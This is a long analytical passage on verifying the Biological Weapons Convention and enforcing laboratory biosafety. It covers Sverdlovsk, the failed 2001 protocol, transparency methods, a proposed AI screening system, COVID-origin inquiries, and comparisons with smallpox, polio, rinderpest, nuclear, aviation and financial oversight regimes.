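An inspector who walks into a virology laboratory will see safety cabinets, incubators, freezers and perhaps some ferrets, whatever the staff are working on. Virologists may weaken a virus for a vaccine by serial passage, which means growing it repeatedly in cells or animals that it doesn't normally infect. They may also pass a bird virus from one ferret to the next to learn whether it could adapt to mammals. Both kinds of work use the same equipment and much of the same daily routine. The two differ in the genetic sequence of the final virus and in what the notebooks record, and staff can destroy a vial or hide a notebook before the inspector arrives.

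Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the inspector would also have to judge what the work was for. The convention forbids biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, but it doesn't list banned organisms. A freezer of anthrax can be lawful if the staff are testing a vaccine, but not if they are preparing a weapon. Stiefel and colleagues divide the evidence into capacity (buildings, equipment, money), capability (knowledge and skill) and intent. Capacity is often the easiest to observe and intent the hardest, although intent may matter most.

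In *The INTENT Framework*, Bijl, Cürük and Ding defend this broad definition because it covers techniques that nobody had thought of in 1972, when the treaty opened for signature. But they acknowledge that it allows disputes. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of dropping a crop pest, the insect *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft. At the BWC meetings that followed, Denmark and the Netherlands said that the convention didn't cover insects. In 2022 Russia told the UN Security Council that it had found evidence of American-backed weapons programmes in Ukraine. Other countries rejected the claim and accused Russia of using the convention to spread disinformation. Without an agreed way to examine such charges, a country that makes a true accusation can't prove it, and there is little to deter false ones.

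A rule on dangerous research could avoid the question of purpose. If states banned making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals, an inspector would have to establish only what the researchers did, not whether they wanted a vaccine, a publication or a weapon. That would remove the hardest part of the BWC's problem, although the rule would also have to tell researchers when to stop if a virus changed unexpectedly.

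### Sverdlovsk and the secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the three states that kept the official copies of the BWC, yet it committed the largest known violation of the treaty. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which appeared to develop drugs and vaccines but secretly developed weapons. Biopreparat and its military counterparts employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. The American government publicly raised its suspicions in 1980, but it could not send anyone to look. The Biological Weapons Convention lets a state complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat story in the United States, and some American scientists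 found it plausible.

The truth came out only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson visited the city. Tissue samples that two local pathologists had hidden showed that the victims had inhaled the anthrax. In a 1994 article in *Science*, the team identified 66 deaths. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and livestock had died in villages farther along the same line.

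A government thus concealed the cause of a major escape for 13 years, even though dozens of people had died in a large city. Evidence of the cause remained in hospitals and weather records throughout, and once a few outside scientists had access to the city, they worked out what had happened within about two years.

Visits revealed less when the hosts were determined to hide something. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. British and American experts, who knew where to look only because of him, visited four of its sites in January 1991. Their hosts had cleaned up the sites and evaded many questions, but the visitors saw test chambers and other facilities that made little sense for civilian work. They left convinced that the programme was offensive, but the Soviet government continued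 to deny it.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

After the Cold War, governments tried to add inspections to the convention, which had none. In 1991 they set up a group of experts, VEREX, to study which ways of checking compliance were technically possible. The group identified 21 potential measures, from monitoring scientific publications to inspecting sites. Negotiators then spent years drafting a binding protocol that would have required states to declare certain facilities and accept visits and investigations.

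The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. According to Stiefel and colleagues, a key argument was that the measures were not feasible and would do little to improve compliance. American officials also said that visits could expose the country's biodefence work and its companies' secrets. Both objections can be true, because an inspection too weak to catch cheats could still reveal a vaccine maker's methods. Better instruments might address the first objection but not the second, which is about whom a government will allow into its laboratories.

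According to Stiefel and colleagues, who stop short of calling for verification, biologists still have no consensus that it is technically practical in its traditional form. The paper points out that biology is more a part of the ordinary economy than missiles and reactors are.

### Traces in drains, blood and invoices

Stiefel and colleagues instead propose "enhanced transparency", meaning anything between the voluntary annual reports that BWC members now exchange and a full verification system. Their paper draws on interviews and a 2024 Amsterdam workshop with more than 30 experts, and lists dozens of ways to find out what a laboratory has been doing. Many of these methods were impossible or much cruder when VEREX reported in 1993.

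On a site visit, inspectors could swab door handles, centrifuges and corners that cleaners miss. They could also sample wastewater and dust from the ventilation system, then compare any genetic material with the research the laboratory had declared. Blood tests could show whether staff had antibodies to a pathogen that the laboratory said it had never held. These tests may be the most useful method for laboratory accidents, since they could also reveal infections that nobody reported. They are also among the most intrusive, because workers must give blood and disclose their medical history.

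Records can reveal secret work even when inspectors find no trace of it in the laboratory. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories culture bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had produced biological weapons. But the Security Council had imposed those inspections on a defeated country, so they don't show that other states would accept similar ones. Checking records is also better at exposing mass production than a dangerous experiment on a virus, which may need only a few small flasks.

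Some of the other signals might mislead inspectors looking for accident risks. Stiefel and colleagues suggest that high electricity use may point to dangerous pathogens, since strict containment needs powerful ventilation. But a laboratory that handles such a pathogen with too little containment would use less electricity and look harmless. Similarly, satellite images can help to identify a building designed for high containment, but not risky work in an ordinary one.

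None of these methods proves that a laboratory is innocent, but together they make cheating harder. The staff of a secret project would have to clean the drains, falsify the invoices, delete the computer logs and keep their stories consistent in interviews. A state with a large weapons programme may accept that much work, but it would be absurd for a university team to do it just to skip a review.

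### Grading laboratories instead of proving intent

Bijl and colleagues try to get round the problem of intent by grading how each facility behaves. Their framework, published by NTI, uses four indicators:

- Technical risk covers dangerous agents that the laboratory cannot justify holding or does not contain properly.
- Executive oversight covers leadership, training and whether a biosafety committee exists.
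- Negligence covers missing safety plans, risk assessments and staff checks.
- Transparency covers willingness to share protocols and accept audits and outside review.

Auditors would score each indicator from Tier 1 (best) to Tier 4 (worst) and could average the scores. A Tier 2 facility is probably peaceful but has inconsistent safety practices. An average in Tier 4 would suggest deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence and could justify a formal investigation. Bijl and colleagues hope governments would tolerate a poor grade more readily than an accusation of making weapons.

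Averaging the scores could hide the laboratories that matter most. Suppose a well-run institute scores 4 for technical risk because it is enhancing a pandemic virus without adequate containment, and 1 for everything else. Its average is 1.75, close to that of a laboratory with minor lapses in its paperwork. Auditors could avoid this by grading each laboratory on its worst score. The framework would also treat a missing safety committee as a warning sign, so a poor country's diagnostic laboratory could get a worse grade than a secret programme that keeps thorough records.

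The framework suits accidents better than weapons. A careless laboratory can start an outbreak whatever its staff intend, so a safety inspector needs to measure negligence. Bijl and colleagues admit that combining the two aims could blur the line between mistakes and violations, and that governments may fight over what counts as "sufficient oversight". They want the framework to include help for poorer countries. The BWC also has no trained auditors or agreed procedures for this work.

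### The proposal for AI-assisted verification

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". A senior American arms control official discussed the plan at a side event in December, but many aspects were still unresolved, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025).

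Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* describes a system that could plausibly read the members' annual reports in several languages and compare them with publications, patents, budgets and purchasing notices. It might flag a laboratory that suddenly bought equipment for highly infectious pathogens, or one that stopped publishing in a field. Human analysts would check each flag, and governments could then question each other under the convention's existing consultation procedure.

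The system would have little official information to use. In 2025, 113 governments submitted annual reports, but 74 restricted access to theirs, leaving 39 public reports from a treaty with nearly 190 members. Software trained on public data would focus most on the countries that disclose the most, and might miss poor countries that publish little or secretive ones that publish nothing. A government could also plant false information to mislead the software.

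Even an accurate system would produce mostly false alarms, because violations are rare. As an illustration with invented rates, suppose it screens 3,500 laboratories, about the number at level 3, and five of them are secretly running forbidden experiments. If it flags four of those five and 5 per cent of the innocent laboratories, it produces about 179 flags, of which about 175 are false. It would help analysts to have 179 laboratories to check instead of 3,500, but nobody could treat a flag as proof of a breach.

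The Georgetown article therefore recommends a voluntary one-year trial of the software on reports and other open sources, with a right of reply for any state the software flags. It also says that the software cannot create a verification system that the members have not agreed to.

### How one government can stop the rest

Members of the BWC take decisions by consensus, so a single government can block what all the others want. At the annual meeting in December 2025, Russia raised the same procedural objections for the third year running. After 90 minutes of consultations, the members agreed to deal only with procedure, although none of the about a dozen delegations that spoke explicitly supported Russia.

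Even a government with nothing to hide might refuse inspections, because a visiting expert could be a spy or could take away knowledge valuable to a competitor. Safeguards can reduce the commercial risk, and Stiefel and colleagues recommend trial visits to find out how inspectors could collect samples while protecting intellectual property. It is harder to reassure a government that sees any foreign inspector in a defence laboratory as a threat to its sovereignty.

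Serious talks on verification resumed only in 2022, after a 21-year deadlock, when members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group must report to a review conference in 2027. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, describes how hard the talks have been. On the first day of the August 2026 session, the chair asked delegates to confirm passages they had already accepted in informal talks, and somebody objected to the first one.

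By the end of that week, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The figure measures the amount of text agreed and doesn't show how hard the rest will be. The chair had set aside some of the most difficult subjects, such as the role of consensus in any new bodies. Agreement on each passage also lapses if the whole report fails.

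Russia and Iran have objected most in recent sessions, but other countries have objected too. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, less than a year after Trump had promised to enforce the treaty. It also proposed deleting a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists that Chinese and American academics had helped to draft. China had wanted the members to "endorse" the code and would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". If governments can't agree on how to refer to a voluntary code, they seem unlikely to agree soon on binding rules for the same scientists.

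The dispute over transfers is older and probably more important. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), some governments want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful use, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports that might help somebody make a weapon. Poorer countries have little reason to open their laboratories to inspectors if richer ones may still refuse to sell them equipment. A generous offer of technology might therefore persuade them to accept inspections when an appeal to safety would not.

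The group has five working days left before the review conference, in a session that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists for 7–11 December 2026. The Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding", although he remained optimistic. Even an agreement would be modest. On verification, the draft would create another working group to continue the discussion. The chair has suggested that the 2027 conference put some decisions into effect at once, since others might have to wait until the next conference in 2032.

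### A pandemic agreement that nobody can sign

A similar quarrel has delayed the Pandemic Agreement. WHO's members adopted it in May 2025 without an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reports. They missed the first deadline, in May 2026. After a ninth round of talks ended on 13 November, they renewed their commitment to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more rounds, in January, February and March.

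Under the annex, a country that finds a dangerous new virus would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that others develop from them. The African Group wants states or regions to keep control of their samples and data. Under its plan, a manufacturer would need one contract for access and another with WHO for sharing benefits (UA.News, *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post*). In September negotiators were still debating which laboratories could take part and what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

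Laboratory safety is a small part of these negotiations. A summary by GHTC (2025), a coalition that promotes new health technologies, lists commitments to improve the management of biological risks in laboratories, including through training, but the agreement creates no right to inspect a laboratory. The delay is weak evidence that governments reject safety rules, because they are arguing about something else. It is much better evidence of how long a universal agreement takes. Four years after COVID-19 vaccines became available, governments had adopted a text without its most contentious part, and a year and a half later they were still negotiating that part.

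### The inquiry into the origin of COVID-19

The search for the origin of COVID-19 depended on China's consent, and the Chinese government withheld much of what investigators asked for. WHO has no power to enter a country uninvited, so it needed China's agreement to send a team to Wuhan, where the first known cases appeared and where the Wuhan Institute of Virology studies bat coronaviruses. The international experts spent four weeks there in January and February 2021, including two weeks in quarantine, and worked jointly with Chinese scientists. Their hosts gave them summaries of the earliest known cases but not all the raw patient data they requested.

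The joint report called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that the team had not investigated that possibility thoroughly enough. In July 2021 he proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and China refused. China says that it has cooperated fully and that the search should move to other countries.

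A new WHO advisory group reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence suggested the COVID-19 virus had passed from animals to people. But the group could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident. China had not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about research and safety conditions in the city's laboratories.

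Investigators knew what they needed, and much of it was ordinary material such as patient records, viral sequences and laboratory files. The methods that Stiefel and colleagues describe would have helped only if investigators had been allowed to use them. China's refusal does not show that its laboratories caused the pandemic, since a government might also refuse out of pride or to avoid setting a precedent. But other countries can't tell whether a government is refusing for those reasons or to hide a laboratory's role.

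Consent was harder to get because it was sought after the outbreak had begun. Before an outbreak, no government knows whose laboratory will come under suspicion, so each might promise to open its records if the others promise the same. Once an outbreak has begun in a particular city, one government holds nearly all the evidence and risks nearly all the blame. An inquiry that needs permission at that point is likely to fail, even though this is when its findings matter most.

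### Which claim of impossibility survives

The claim that no regime will cover every country is well supported. Under consensus rules, one government can block a treaty, and a treaty adopted without the objectors doesn't bind them. Even after half a century, a few countries, including Israel, have not joined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). A universal system of laboratory inspections with penalties is very unlikely within the next decade, more because of politics than because of the small equipment Rees points to. A catastrophe could change that, since governments sometimes become more willing to cooperate after one.

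Nobody can reliably detect violations in secret work, but detection is much easier in open research. A state can probably hide a few flasks of virus unless somebody defects or falls ill. University teams disclose their work when they publish their methods. Companies and private laboratories fall in between, and whether their violations can be detected depends on who else sees their purchases, samples and staff. Most of the research at issue in the gain-of-function debate has appeared in journals, so poor detection is a smaller obstacle to rules on accidents than to a ban on weapons. But an experiment appears in a journal only after the danger has passed or the accident has happened.

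Enforcement could still be useful even if it were incomplete. As the earlier example of the $5 million fine showed, a penalty can deter even when inspectors miss most breaches. Tax authorities, too, collect most of what people owe while auditing only a small fraction of them. Rees's own comparison therefore supports having an imperfect regime. Such a regime would be weakest when a government runs a dangerous laboratory itself, because the authority that is supposed to impose the fine would then be the violator.

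## Inspection systems that already exist for laboratories, reactors and airlines

Russia and the United States each let outside experts regularly inspect a government laboratory that keeps smallpox virus, which shows that some states will open even their most dangerous laboratories to foreigners. Separate inspection systems cover poliovirus and rinderpest virus, and much larger ones cover reactors, nuclear material, airlines and banks. Together, these systems are a fairer test of what enforcement can achieve than the stalled talks on the Biological Weapons Convention alone.

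### Smallpox virus at two sites

The world has been officially free of smallpox since 1980, and only the CDC in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk, may now keep the virus. An accident helped bring about this restriction. In 1978, less than a year after the last natural case, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England died of smallpox, apparently caught from a laboratory on the floor below. Over the next few years, other laboratories destroyed their samples or sent them to an authorized holder. According to the National Academies' *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999), both sites file inventories with WHO and may work with the virus only at biosafety level 4.

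In 2007 the World Health Assembly told WHO to inspect both smallpox virus repositories every two years. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists 15 visits since 2009, all by independent experts. The visits are scheduled, so nobody has to suspect an accident first. The experts usually come when the laboratory has shut down for annual maintenance. This lets them into areas they could not easily enter while staff were handling live virus, but they don't see how staff handle it.

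Inspectors grade each finding by urgency, and WHO publishes their reports after removing sensitive details. In April and May 2026, inspectors at the CDC found nothing that needed immediate correction but asked for a plan to deal with lesser points (WHO, 2026). A bad report carries no fixed penalty. WHO cannot fine or close a laboratory, but its member states could withdraw their support for keeping the virus. They endorsed keeping it in 2024 and plan another review for 2029, according to *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, WHO's page on the committee that oversees all research on the live virus.

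The inspections have continued despite very bad relations between the two host countries. Russia admitted the inspectors in October 2023 and November 2025, after invading Ukraine and while raising objections at BWC meetings. One likely reason is that each government wants the other's stocks inspected and could hardly insist on that if it refused inspections itself.

WHO has not always kept to the two-year interval. No inspectors visited the CDC between May 2019 and May 2022, or VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, presumably because of the pandemic. In September 2019 a gas explosion during repairs at VECTOR started a fire and injured a worker. Russian officials said that part of the building held no dangerous organisms, but WHO's inspectors did not return for another four years.

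In the best-known lapse, the United States unknowingly held smallpox for more than 30 years at an unauthorized site that no inspector had reason to visit. The vials turned up at the National Institutes of Health in July 2014, in a cardboard box in a Food and Drug Administration refrigerator, where they had probably been since the 1950s. Some of the virus was still alive, according to ContagionLive's *Is the U.S. a Pandora's box of laboratory biosafety failures?* Police helped take the vials to Atlanta, where the CDC confirmed overnight that they contained smallpox DNA and then notified WHO, according to the CDC statement in Infection Control Today.

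Inspections of authorized sites can also miss deliberate violations. The Soviet Union was one of the two official holders of the smallpox virus while its weapons scientists were working on it.

### Poliovirus and a deadline for 70 facilities

Two of the three types of wild poliovirus now survive only in laboratories, vaccine plants and freezers. WHO sets the safety requirements for places that keep them, while each government decides which of its facilities need the virus, according to *Key points and Frequently asked questions on containment* (2025) from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership between WHO and other organisations. A national authority from the country that chose to keep the virus audits the facilities first, and an international commission then has to endorse its decision.

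A poliovirus facility can earn three certificates, and the third, or full, certificate confirms that it meets every requirement. According to GPEI's *Country progress towards poliovirus containment certification* (2026), only 10 of the 70 facilities in 20 countries had the full certificate on 3 August 2026. Another 50 had only the first certificate, had let it expire or had never held one. The United States has 22 of the facilities, and Russia and China have seven each, but none of these 36 had the full certificate. Nine countries had at least one fully certified facility, and six of them had only one facility to certify.

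The commission wants every facility fully certified by the end of 2026. The first full certificate went to a Belgian facility in March 2025, more than nine years after the commission had declared type 2 poliovirus eradicated. Three facilities had full certificates by November 2025, according to GPEI's *Three facilities holding poliovirus achieve full containment certification* (2025), and nine by March 2026, according to GPEI (2026). Only one more had been certified by August. Meeting the deadline would take 60 more certificates in five months, so the commission will almost certainly miss it.

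In principle, a facility without a certificate may not handle eradicated types of poliovirus, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. But governments have let facilities keep these viruses while they work towards certification. Strict enforcement would be hard because some of the facilities make polio vaccine, and closing them could leave more children exposed to the disease.

Accidents have continued in the meantime. Bandyopadhyay, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Facility-Associated Release of Polioviruses into Communities*, found seven documented incidents between 1988 and 2017 in which poliovirus probably came from a laboratory or vaccine plant. In 1992 a worker at a Dutch plant infected his young son. In 2014 a Belgian plant released about 10 trillion infectious virus particles into the sewers, though nobody is known to have caught polio as a result. In 2017 a tube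 came loose at another Dutch plant, and an employee shed the virus for about four weeks. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suspect that other incidents went unreported because reporting rules used to be lax.

The Netherlands has since found that it can detect such infections by sampling sewage around facilities that keep poliovirus. On 21 November 2022, scientists identified wild poliovirus type 3 in one of the samples. Duizer, Ruijs and colleagues (2023) report in *Wild poliovirus type 3 (WPV3)-shedding event following detection in environmental surveillance* that the authorities tested all 51 employees with access to that strain, found one who was infected and isolated that person until the shedding stopped. They found no further spread. Sewage sampling detected an infection that an inspector on a scheduled visit would almost certainly have missed, and it did not depend on anyone admitting to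 a mistake.

### Rinderpest virus at eight approved facilities

Rinderpest, or cattle plague, killed enormous numbers of cattle until vaccination eliminated it. In 2011 the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) declared the world free of the disease. That year 44 laboratories in 35 countries reported keeping the virus. Ten years later, Budke, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2022), in *Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication*, counted 14 institutes in 12 countries still holding it.

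WOAH and FAO approve facilities for a few years at a time. In May 2026 WOAH's members voted 104 to none, with four abstentions, to renew or extend the approvals (WOAH, *Final Report of the 93rd General Session*, 2026). The eight facilities are in China, Ethiopia, France, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. One is at Pirbright, the site of the 2007 foot-and-mouth leak.

The conditions of approval, which the draft resolution spells out in WOAH's *Designation of Facilities Holding Rinderpest Virus Containing Material* (2026), are stricter than anything that applies to pandemic viruses in general:

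- The facility keeps an up-to-date inventory and shares it with WOAH and FAO.
- It asks both organisations for permission before it works with the virus or ships it elsewhere.
- It reports any breach of containment, even if no virus gets out.
- It accepts regular inspections and pays for them.
- It keeps reducing its stock until only vaccines and the material for making them remain.

Outside experts inspected one facility in April 2026 because it had recently moved. A joint committee also reviewed how well all eight facilities had met their conditions and how well they had corrected earlier faults. A facility that does badly can lose its approval and is then supposed to destroy its virus or hand it over.

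Scientists are often reluctant to destroy a virus they may want to study later, so WOAH and FAO help laboratories sequence rinderpest virus and publish its genome first. The United Kingdom has now destroyed all its wild rinderpest virus. Destroying stocks reduces the risk of an accidental escape, but the published genomes add some risk of misuse because they make the virus easier to rebuild.

Laboratories outside the approved group have been harder to deal with. In 2021 two of the six unapproved institutes said they had no plans to give up their stocks. Four of the 14 holders worked below biosafety level 3, which WOAH's members had set as the minimum ten years earlier. Several directors did not know exactly what was in their freezers. Even an approved facility discovered rinderpest in samples of a related virus of sheep and goats. The contamination had probably happened in the late 1990s,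 when staff were working with both viruses, and it went unnoticed for about 20 years. The facility destroyed the samples and, according to its records, had not sent them to anyone.

WHO has no comparable inspection system for influenza or coronaviruses. The 2024 resolution on laboratory biological risk asked it to provide technical help and baseline standards and to monitor countries' progress (WHO, 2025), but not to inspect laboratories.

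### Reactor safety and the Convention on Nuclear Safety

The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant spread radioactive material across Europe, and the Soviet government at first concealed it. Governments responded with a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents and later with the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which came into force in 1996. In *COVID-19 lab leak theory highlights glaring lack of global biosecurity regulation*, Gillespie (2021) recommends the convention as a model for laboratories because following it would mean enforced global standards and independent inspections.

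Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, each member writes a report every three years on the safety of its civil nuclear power plants. The other members read it, send written questions and discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna. Nobody visits a plant under the convention, and a poor report brings criticism but no penalty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends safety teams to plants, but only when the host government invites them. Plant operators also review each other through the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which they founded after Chernobyl, but they largely keep the results private.

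Peer review probably helps regulators who want to improve, but it has not been strong enough to correct serious weaknesses. Japan took part in the reviews for years while its nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it separated the two only after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Switzerland then proposed an amendment that would have required countries to upgrade older plants. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 the members settled for a non-binding declaration.

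The European Union required Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia to close eight unsafe Soviet-designed reactors as a condition of joining, and helped pay for the closures. All eight had closed by the end of 2009. The three governments had been discussing their reactors under the Convention on Nuclear Safety since the 1990s, so the prospect of membership and the money probably persuaded them to close the reactors.

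### Counting uranium and plutonium

The IAEA's safeguards are meant to detect whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material and let inspectors check it. The five nuclear powers the treaty recognises accept inspections only where they choose to.

IAEA inspections of nuclear material resemble a bank audit. An operator records how much uranium or plutonium enters and leaves, and inspectors compare the records with their own measurements. They also seal containers and install cameras. The IAEA's benchmark for the amount needed to make a first bomb is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. Inspectors visit some sites far more often than others, depending on how much material is there and how quickly somebody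 could turn it into a weapon.

Even this accounting is imprecise at a large plant. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai plant could not account for 206 kilograms of the roughly 7 tonnes of plutonium it had handled over 25 years. That amount would be enough for about 25 bombs. Later calculations explained most of the gap, and nobody has shown that any plutonium was stolen.

Safeguards have been worst at finding nuclear activities that governments don't declare. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran part of a secret nuclear weapons programme at Tuwaitha, a site IAEA inspectors visited regularly. The agency responded with a stronger, voluntary agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places at short notice and lets them swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material.

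If inspectors find a breach, the IAEA's board can report the country to the UN Security Council. In 1992 samples from North Korea showed that it had produced plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had detected the violation 14 years before the test, so the failure was in other governments' response. Inspectors can also lose access quickly. Iran suspended cooperation after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

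Still, very few countries have built nuclear weapons since safeguards began, and most of those that did had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Safeguards helped keep the number down, but so did alliances, cost and public opinion.

### Airlines that cannot land abroad

An airline needs a foreign country's permission to land there. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, countries have to recognise each other's aircraft and pilot certificates only if these meet international minimum standards. A government that doubts another country's standards can therefore refuse that country's airlines without breaking the treaty.

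The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country's regulator supervises its airlines. It now chooses countries for audit partly by risk, and it publishes the results. It cannot ground an aircraft, but the United States and the European Union make their own assessments and act on them. If the US regulator gives a country a failing grade, that country's airlines can't add flights to the United States, and American airlines can't sell seats on their flights under a shared flight number. The EU can ban a single airline or all of a country's airlines.

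Indonesia had several serious crashes in the mid-2000s, and in 2007 the EU banned all Indonesian airlines. The government strengthened its regulator, and the EU readmitted the airlines in stages, finishing in June 2018. Indonesia's ICAO audit score rose from about 45 per cent in 2014 to about 80 per cent in 2017. Mexico lost its top American aviation safety rating in 2021 and recovered it in 2023, after reforming its aviation law.

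The audits cover only part of what makes flying safe. Four months after the EU lifted its last bans on Indonesian airlines, a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to Indonesia's Lion Air crashed and killed 189 people. Investigators blamed the aircraft's control software, maintenance and the crew's response. The American regulator, which grades other countries' safety oversight, had approved the software without catching the fatal fault.

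### A list that frightens banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) influences almost every country, even though it is not based on a treaty. The G7 governments created it in 1989 to combat money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. It issues 40 recommendations, and officials from other countries evaluate each government's laws and results at intervals of several years. A country with serious weaknesses usually gets about a year to improve. If it doesn't, FATF puts it on the "grey list" and agrees on a plan with it. FATF puts the worst cases on a blacklist and asks its members to take countermeasures against them.

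The grey list imposes no formal sanctions, but banks and investors treat a listed country as riskier. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund that listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. That may overstate the effect, since investors may have been losing confidence in some of these countries anyway. Pakistan was on the list from 2018 to 2022 and got off it by completing a 34-point reform programme.

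Governments find it easier to pass laws against money laundering than to catch the launderers. By FATF's own count in 2022, compliance with its technical standards had risen from 36 to 76 per cent in about ten years, but results lagged well behind. North Korea and Iran have stayed on the blacklist for years without giving in, probably because sanctions had already cut them off from most banks. Powerful countries may also escape the blacklist. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it over the next two years, despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

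The method also harms organizations that have done nothing wrong. Some banks respond by closing the accounts of charities and small businesses in poor countries, because checking them costs more than they bring in. If funders and suppliers treated laboratories this way, an honest diagnostic laboratory in a listed country could lose its test kits because of a failure elsewhere.

### Which conditions pandemic research meets

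Four conditions help explain why some of these systems work better than others. The table shows how far each system meets them and then applies them to research on pandemic pathogens.

| System | Few sites | A listed object | Little lost by complying | Violators lose access to a market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox virus | Yes: 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Poliovirus | Fairly: 70 | Yes | No: costly upgrades | No |
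| Rinderpest virus | Yes: 8 approved | Yes | Yes | No |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | No: about 400 reactors | Yes | No: costly upgrades | No |
| IAEA safeguards | No: over 1,000 | Yes | Yes, unless a state wants a bomb | Partly: suppliers may refuse to sell |
| Aviation audits | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| FATF | No | No | Varies | Yes |
| **Pandemic-pathogen research** | **Only for the riskiest work** | **Partly** | **For reporting, not for bans** | **Partly** |

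None of the existing systems meets all four conditions, though a condition that is strongly met can partly make up for one that is missing. Aviation and finance involve far more sites than any inspector could visit, but exclusion from the market is so expensive that governments police their own companies. Smallpox and rinderpest have no such market, yet few people want to do anything with those viruses that the rules forbid. Polio has a definite list of viruses and a manageable number of sites, but most facilities are still late because upgrading them is expensive and nobody wants to shut them. These explanations are plausible but unproven, since there are only seven systems to compare.

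Pandemic research meets the first condition only if the rules are narrow. About a dozen laboratories do the riskiest gain-of-function work, fewer than the number of poliovirus facilities, but a rule covering every biosafety level 3 laboratory would apply to thousands.

Researchers would lose little by complying with a rule that required only declarations and accident reports, as long as funders did not punish them for reporting, whereas a ban would end their project. The rinderpest system avoided most of this conflict between regulation and research because the disease had been eradicated and scientists could keep the virus's genome sequence after destroying the virus.

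Research funders can already exclude some violators. A laboratory anywhere in the world that takes American government money has to follow the NIH's rules on reporting accidents with altered genetic material, and can lose the money if it doesn't (Gillum, Vogel and Moritz, 2021, *Reporting all biosafety errors could improve labs worldwide*). Company and military laboratories that don't need such money would have little to fear from exclusion, like a country that has already lost its access to foreign banks.

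### Why an experiment cannot be counted like uranium

Inspectors can track uranium by quantity because it doesn't multiply. If 500 kilograms enter a plant, all of it must still be there, have left or have gone into waste, so inspectors who find a shortage know that something is wrong. This method doesn't work for a virus, because a technician can thaw one vial, grow enough to fill a hundred and put a single vial back. The inventory would still be correct, wherever the other 99 went.

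An inventory also can't show what somebody did with a virus. If an experiment turns a permitted virus into a more dangerous one, the new virus isn't on any list until the researchers report it. Rinderpest facilities deal with this by asking WOAH and FAO for permission before they begin an experiment, but the two organizations depend mainly on the facilities to ask.

Airline inspections are also a poor model for laboratories. A laboratory infection can go unnoticed because it may look like ordinary flu, whereas everyone hears about an airliner crash. A country can ban a foreign airline's aircraft from landing, but a laboratory can run a dangerous experiment without sending anything abroad. Dutch sewage sampling worked because wild type 3 poliovirus no longer circulates, so any trace had to come from a facility. Finding a common influenza strain in sewage would not show that it came from a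 laboratory, though finding one with an unusual engineered sequence might.

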